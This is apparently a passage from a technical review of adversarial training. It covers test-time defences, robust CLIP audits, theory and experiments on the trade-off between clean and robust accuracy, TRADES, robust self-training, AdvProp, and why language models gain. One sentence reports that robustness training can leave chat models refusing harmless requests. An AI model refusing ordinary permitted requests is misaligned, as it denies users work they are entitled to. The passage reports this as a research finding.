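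These figures come from standard attacks, and Jiang and colleagues describe none designed to defeat DOC. An attacker who knows about the correction could search for a perturbation that still works after it is applied. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to such attacks. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" classifier lost most of its apparent robustness when researchers adapted the attack to it, and the same could happen to DOC. DOC avoids training, but it makes every prediction slower because each image needs four gradient steps, plus extra passes for the noise estimate.

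### When the changes are natural

All these defences train for small changes to pixels. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, examined what happens when images are difficult for other reasons. Their audit, from April 2026, covers 22 models, including four FARE and two TeCoA encoders, and three tasks: classifying images, answering questions about them and marking the area that a phrase describes. The test images were of three kinds:

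- images with misleading text, such as a photograph of a cat with the word "dog" on it;
- ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that people recognise easily but that an older type of classifier got wrong;
- generated pictures of animals in odd scenes, with prompts optimised to produce images that a classifier gets wrong.

In most cases, the robust CLIP models did worse than ordinary CLIP. They correctly classified 34.17% of ImageNet-A and 31.6% of RTA-100, a set of photographs of objects with misleading labels attached. Ordinary CLIP scored higher on both, although the two groups had similar accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. Heatmaps of the image areas that influenced the predictions suggest that the robust models use the image more evenly but still rely too much on written words.

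These tests are only loosely "natural", since some of the text was added digitally and the animal pictures were made to cause errors. The audit also compares groups of models that may differ in size and design, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

Xing and colleagues' comparison is more controlled because they fine-tuned the same CLIP model they used as the baseline. The table shows accuracy on unattacked images from ImageNet and four related datasets. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

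| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.75% | 65.10% | 29.71% | 39.47% | 33.28% |
| PMG-AFT | 61.74% | 59.94% | 12.32% | 36.91% | 21.47% |
| AdvFLYP with all penalties | 52.43% | 60.40% | 13.32% | 37.07% | 22.36% |

Both methods cut CLIP's accuracy by more than half on ImageNet-A and by about a third on ObjectNet. PMG-AFT, which trained on ImageNet, slightly improved accuracy there, so a developer who tested only on ImageNet would have missed these losses. Training on web captions, as AdvFLYP did, hardly reduced the losses, and AdvFLYP scored at most one point higher than PMG-AFT on each of the four related datasets.

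SigLIP2, a newer family of image and text encoders trained with a different loss and different data, had the best overall results in the audit. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied or better chosen data may explain its lead, but they did not test the effect of the data separately from the other differences between the models.

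## When does the training cost clean accuracy, and when does it raise it?

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs in some experiments and raises it in others. In the FreeLB paper, Zhu and colleagues summarize earlier work in which the method had lowered image classifiers' clean accuracy by as much as 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet but had made language models more accurate. FreeLB then raised most GLUE scores, and VILLA did the same for questions about pictures. The losses also include chat models that refuse harmless requests and robust CLIP encoders that misclassify ordinary photographs.

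In the classic example of a loss, from 2017, Mądry and colleagues used a wide residual network that reached 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, but 87.3% after PGD training with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. A 20-step PGD attack reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 45.8%. On MNIST, PGD training lowered clean accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.8%, although the radius was 0.3, almost ten times as large. The size of the perturbation therefore can't explain the drop unless the data are also taken into account.

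### Strong and weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable for some data. They construct a classification task in which the label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

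Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely on this average because it predicts the label better than the strong feature does.

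An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. Their average then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ in this model has

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

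With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The bound comes from counting cases. In about five of every 100 clean inputs, the strong feature is wrong and conflicts with the weak features. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most one mistake in the 100, so it can follow the strong feature in at most one of those five conflicts. The attack creates conflicts in the 95 inputs where the strong feature is right. These look exactly like the clean conflicts, so the classifier again follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time and gets at most 19 of the 95 right.

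More data would not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues show that, on this distribution, ordinary training gives a linear classifier over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives it 95% on both.

Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks also use brittle patterns that people ignore. A network that can no longer use those patterns would then lose accuracy. This is their reply to the objection that an accurate and robust classifier must exist, since people recognise images accurately and barely notice adversarial perturbations. They found some support for their explanation on MNIST, where giving a linear classifier more of the pixels that correlate weakly with the label raised its clean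 accuracy and lowered its robustness.

### How far apart are real classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real images resemble this model by measuring the smallest max-norm distance between images with different labels. If two such images are closer than 2ε, an attacker can turn both into the same image, so no classifier can label both correctly under attack. If all such pairs are further apart, a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inevitable.

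| Dataset | Twice the attack radius | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The distances exceed twice the attack radius on all four datasets once a few duplicates and very noisy images are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

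They then prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are this far apart. This classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. Suppose the CIFAR-10 distances hold for all possible images. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 0.212 from every other class. After a perturbation of 0.031, the attack radius for CIFAR-10, it is at most 0.031 from the cats and at least 0.181 from the other classes, so the classifier still picks cat.

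Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification. Their proof that a robust and accurate classifier exists is sound, but it requires knowing every possible image of each class. With a finite training set, a new image of a cat may well be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat.

The measurements also can't rule out the mechanism that Tsipras and colleagues describe. In the example above, with 10,000 weak features and an attack radius of 0.06, two inputs with different labels differ by random amounts in every weak feature, and the largest of these differences is usually above 5. Even the closest pair in a sample the size of CIFAR-10 would be more than 4 apart. The data would easily pass the distance test, yet the trade-off in that model is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues point out that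 the model's classes do overlap, because a normal distribution has no limits, and they acknowledge that their measurements concern samples and not the full distribution. The distances show that the benchmark images themselves don't force a loss of accuracy, but they don't show whether a network can learn to avoid one.

### Underfitting and overfitting

Linear models offer a simple account of when adversarial training should help. Goodfellow and colleagues worked it out for logistic regression, where the fast gradient sign step is the exact worst case. If the score for the right label is s, the worst perturbation lowers it to

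s − ε · ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For the linear model with 1,000 inputs described earlier, this handicap is 1. An example with a score of 5 drops to 4 and its loss hardly changes, while one with a score of 0.5 drops to −0.5 and now counts as a mistake. The handicap discourages large weights, which helps a model that overfits. A model that already struggles to fit its data only does worse, as Goodfellow and colleagues note.

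The same pattern appears in deep networks of different sizes. Mądry and colleagues found that their smallest MNIST networks failed to learn under PGD training and predicted the same digit for every image, although they learned with ordinary training. Yang and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST with a strong setting of TRADES, a robust training loss. The smaller network's clean accuracy fell from 99.20% to 97.54%. It was underfitting, since it classified only 97.50% of its training images correctly. The larger network was big enough to avoid losing clean accuracy on this easy dataset. Its clean accuracy went from 99.51% to 99.59%, and its robust accuracy was 98.73% at a radius of 0.1.

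On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the networks fit the training images but do much worse on new ones. Yang and colleagues trained a network with PGD that reached 99.84% clean and about 93% robust accuracy on its training images, but only 83.51% and 43.51% on test images. Ordinary training gave 93.81% clean test accuracy. The PGD-trained network's training results show that it was large enough to be both accurate and robust on 50,000 images.

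This suggests that better regularisation should reduce the loss of clean accuracy, and dropout did so to some extent. With a moderate TRADES setting, dropout raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.55% to 86.43% and robust accuracy from 46.63% to 49.01%. On SVHN, it raised the best clean accuracy of any robust network to 95.19%, compared with 96.66% for an ordinary network with dropout. The gap on CIFAR-10 was still more than seven points, so the experiment does not fully support the claim that the trade-off comes only from current training methods.

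### How correct extra examples can do harm

Training on more correctly labelled examples can make a model generalise worse. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can happen even in linear regression without noise, where the true model is perfectly accurate and robust.

Suppose the true coefficients of two inputs are 4 and 0, and the training data contain no information about either. A method that picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data will set both to 0. Now add one correctly labelled example in which both inputs are 1. Its label is 4, so the coefficients must add up to 4, and the smallest such pair is 2 and 2. The error in the first coefficient falls from 4 to 2, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 2. If the inputs are uncorrelated and average zero, with a variance of 1 for the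 first and 10 for the second, the expected squared error rises from 1 × 16 = 16 to 1 × 4 + 10 × 4 = 44.

The harm comes from the rule for choosing coefficients when the data don't fully determine them. This rule spreads the new information over both coefficients, so the extra example does harm even though it isn't misleading. With enough data, the coefficients are fully determined and the harm disappears. Raghunathan and colleagues found the same trend on CIFAR-10, where the gap in clean error between PGD training and ordinary training shrank as they used more labelled images.

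In apparent contrast, Tsipras and colleagues report that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. The two findings are compatible if the loss in clean accuracy first grows and then shrinks as data are added. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and others from the same year that predicts this curve for weak attackers. For attackers strong enough to change the true answer, the study predicts a loss that no amount of data removes.

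### TRADES: choosing a point on the curve

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, take the trade-off as given and let the user choose. They start from the fact that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. Either it gets the clean input wrong, or it gets the clean input right but a decision boundary lies within the radius:

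robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The 2017 CIFAR-10 network has a clean error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2%, so its boundary error is 41.5%. Most of its failures under attack are on images that it classifies correctly without the attack.

PGD training uses one loss for both kinds of failure. TRADES gives each its own term and minimises the average of

L( p(x), y ) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( p(x), p(x + δ) ).

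The first term compares the clean prediction with the label. The second, weighted by 1/λ, compares the clean and perturbed predictions and pushes the boundary away from the data. It has almost the same form as the VAT penalty and also needs no label. TRADES differs from VAT mainly in its purpose and in its search for the perturbation, which takes ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10, while VAT usually takes one.

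Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.031 and a 20-step attack.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight grows, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 gains about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. From 1 to 5, the gain and loss are nearly equal. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.1, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

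Changing the loss function can also improve the trade-off itself. On a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 1 reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with the 87.30% and 47.04% that Zhang and colleagues list for PGD training under the same kind of attack. Part of the drop in clean accuracy from PGD training was therefore avoidable. With a weight of 6, TRADES had higher robust accuracy (56.61%) but lower clean accuracy (84.92%).

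Zhang and colleagues also give an example where clean accuracy and robustness conflict completely. Inputs lie on a line, and the label alternates between stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier has no clean errors, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% error with or without an attack. Yang and colleagues looked for this situation in their image datasets and did not find it.

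### Adding images without labels

If a shortage of data causes part of the loss, unlabelled images should help. Robust self-training (RST) uses them in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both sets, with an ordinary loss on the clean images and a robust loss on perturbed ones.

The ordinary classifier is fragile, but it is accurate on clean images, and those are the only images it labels in step 2. Training on its labels keeps the new network's clean predictions close to those of the ordinary classifier, while the robust loss makes them stable. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that RST never has a higher clean error than ordinary training and that its robust error equals its clean error. An earlier paper, *Adversarial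 Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), found that self-training removed most of the increase in clean error in a toy problem where the true function is a staircase. A few labels were enough because the ordinary model could label the rest of the line.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images. They measured robust accuracy against a 20-step gradient attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

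| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust consistency only | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| RST with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| RST with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With PGD, the unlabelled images raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. Unlabelled images also improve ordinary training, so RST should be compared with the 96.4% clean accuracy that ordinary training reaches with them. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the unlabelled images and by 4.6 with them.

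The "robust consistency" row shows an extension of VAT that trains the network to make stable predictions on the unlabelled images without assigning them labels. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower than that of TRADES trained without extra data. At this radius, the network therefore needed to learn what the extra images showed as well as keep its predictions on them stable.

The images in this experiment came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from, so they suited the task unusually well. Where no such collection exists, a generative model could produce the extra images, and the ordinary classifier could label them in the same way. The generated images would help only if they varied more than the training images and still looked like the right class.

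The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues trained another network on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about 10% of their width. For each image, they tried ten random changes and kept the worst. Clean accuracy rose from 94.6% with ordinary training to 95.0%, and robust accuracy, measured under a search over rotations and shifts, rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Training on a single random change per image gave 95.1% clean and 67.7% robust accuracy, so choosing the worst of ten improved robustness but not clean accuracy.

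### AdvProp: separate statistics for perturbed images

AdvProp, a 2019 method, used perturbed images to raise the clean accuracy of ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet is also the dataset for which Zhu and colleagues cite the largest losses in clean accuracy. AdvProp changes how the network handles batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the values inside a network by subtracting their average over the current minibatch and dividing by their standard deviation. During training, the network also keeps running averages of these statistics, which it uses later to process single images.

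Perturbed images produce different statistics from clean ones. Suppose one internal value averages 0 on clean images and 2 on perturbed ones. If a minibatch contains equal numbers of both, the network subtracts their shared mean of 1 from every value. The later layers then learn from clean values centred on −1 and perturbed values centred on 1, so neither group is centred on 0 as it would be if normalized separately.

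AdvProp normalises clean and perturbed images separately. Both pass through the same weights, but the network computes and stores separate statistics for each and uses only the clean set at test time. The weights can therefore learn from the perturbed images without those images distorting the normalisation of the clean ones. This may help explain why Tsipras and colleagues found that simply adding clean images to the adversarial minibatches did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

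AdvProp is evidence that part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from normalizing clean and adversarial images with shared statistics, rather than from a conflict between useful features. But AdvProp is designed to improve clean accuracy, and a network that uses clean-image statistics at test time is not guaranteed to be robust to attacks.

### Why do language models gain?

Zhu and colleagues attribute FreeLB's gains to invariance. They cite a theoretical result that a learning method invariant to T transformations can have a generalisation error up to √T times smaller, or 1.7 times for three perturbations. This can't be the full explanation, because PGD training also makes an image classifier more invariant to perturbations but less accurate. Language must differ from images in some relevant way, and there are four obvious candidates.

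Tsipras and colleagues found that, with full training sets, the clean accuracy of image classifiers falls as the radius grows. FreeLB's perturbations are small, so its radius may be in the range where the loss is negligible. However, Goodfellow and colleagues improved clean accuracy on MNIST with a radius of a quarter of the pixel range. In the word-substitution benchmark, FreeLB++ removed the radius limit, and BERT's clean accuracy on news articles was still higher than with ordinary training. Pixel and embedding radii also have no common unit. A fair test would express the radius as a fraction of the distance between classes, then gradually increase it for an image classifier and a language model until both lost accuracy.

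**Small fine-tuning sets.** RoBERTa's largest gains from FreeLB were on two small tasks, RTE and CoLA, which fits the finding that adversarial training helped on MNIST when images were scarce. The test results for BERT-base fit this pattern less well. FreeLB added 1.1 points on MNLI and 1.3 on QNLI, both with more than 100,000 examples, but lowered the F1 score on MRPC, which has only 3,700. Scarce data also can't explain why adversarial training doesn't lower language models' clean accuracy on large datasets. Miyato and colleagues reduced the error on DBpedia with 560,000 labelled texts, far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Because these tasks differ in much more than size, a more informative experiment would be to take one large task, such as MNLI, and train on progressively smaller parts of it with and without perturbations.

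**Perturbations that match no real input.** Perturbing embeddings may hurt clean accuracy less than perturbing real inputs does. An ordinary test sentence never contains a perturbed embedding, so a model can learn to ignore such perturbations without losing anything it needs for real text, whereas a perturbed image is still a possible image. The best support comes from the IMDB classifiers of Altinisik and colleagues, which became slightly more accurate when trained with PGD on embeddings and less accurate when trained on texts edited by an attack. But edits that changed a review's meaning could have caused that loss instead. The accuracy gains from training on rotated photographs and perturbed digits count against this explanation, since those are real inputs. The evidence lacks a comparison between training a vision-language model on perturbed region features and training it on perturbed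 pixels, with perturbations of matched strength.

A model reads text as embeddings from a fixed table. If the perturbation radius is less than half the smallest distance between any two entries, a classifier can always undo the perturbation by moving each embedding back to the nearest entry. Its robust accuracy then equals its clean accuracy, so robustness doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy. This argument is stronger than the one for images because it covers every possible text, not just the distances in a sample. Digital images are discrete too, but a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker move each pixel by up to eight brightness levels, so rounding doesn't recover the original.

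Discreteness therefore matters only in combination with the radius, and it explains why clean accuracy need not fall but not why it should rise. Discrete inputs aren't necessary for a gain either, because in VILLA, perturbing only the continuous region features helped as much as perturbing only the words. The radius experiments on FreeLB come closest to testing the discreteness explanation, but their results don't include the distances between embeddings. Repeating them with radii above and below half the smallest distance between embeddings would show whether clean accuracy changes at that point.

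It is also unclear whether the accuracy gains on language tasks depend on finding the worst direction. For rotated photographs, random changes raised clean accuracy as much as worst-case ones did, and NEFTune's random noise did better than FreeLB in the one comparison on instruction tuning. Running FreeLB on RTE and CoLA with random steps of the same length instead of ascent steps would separate the effect of the search from that of the noise.
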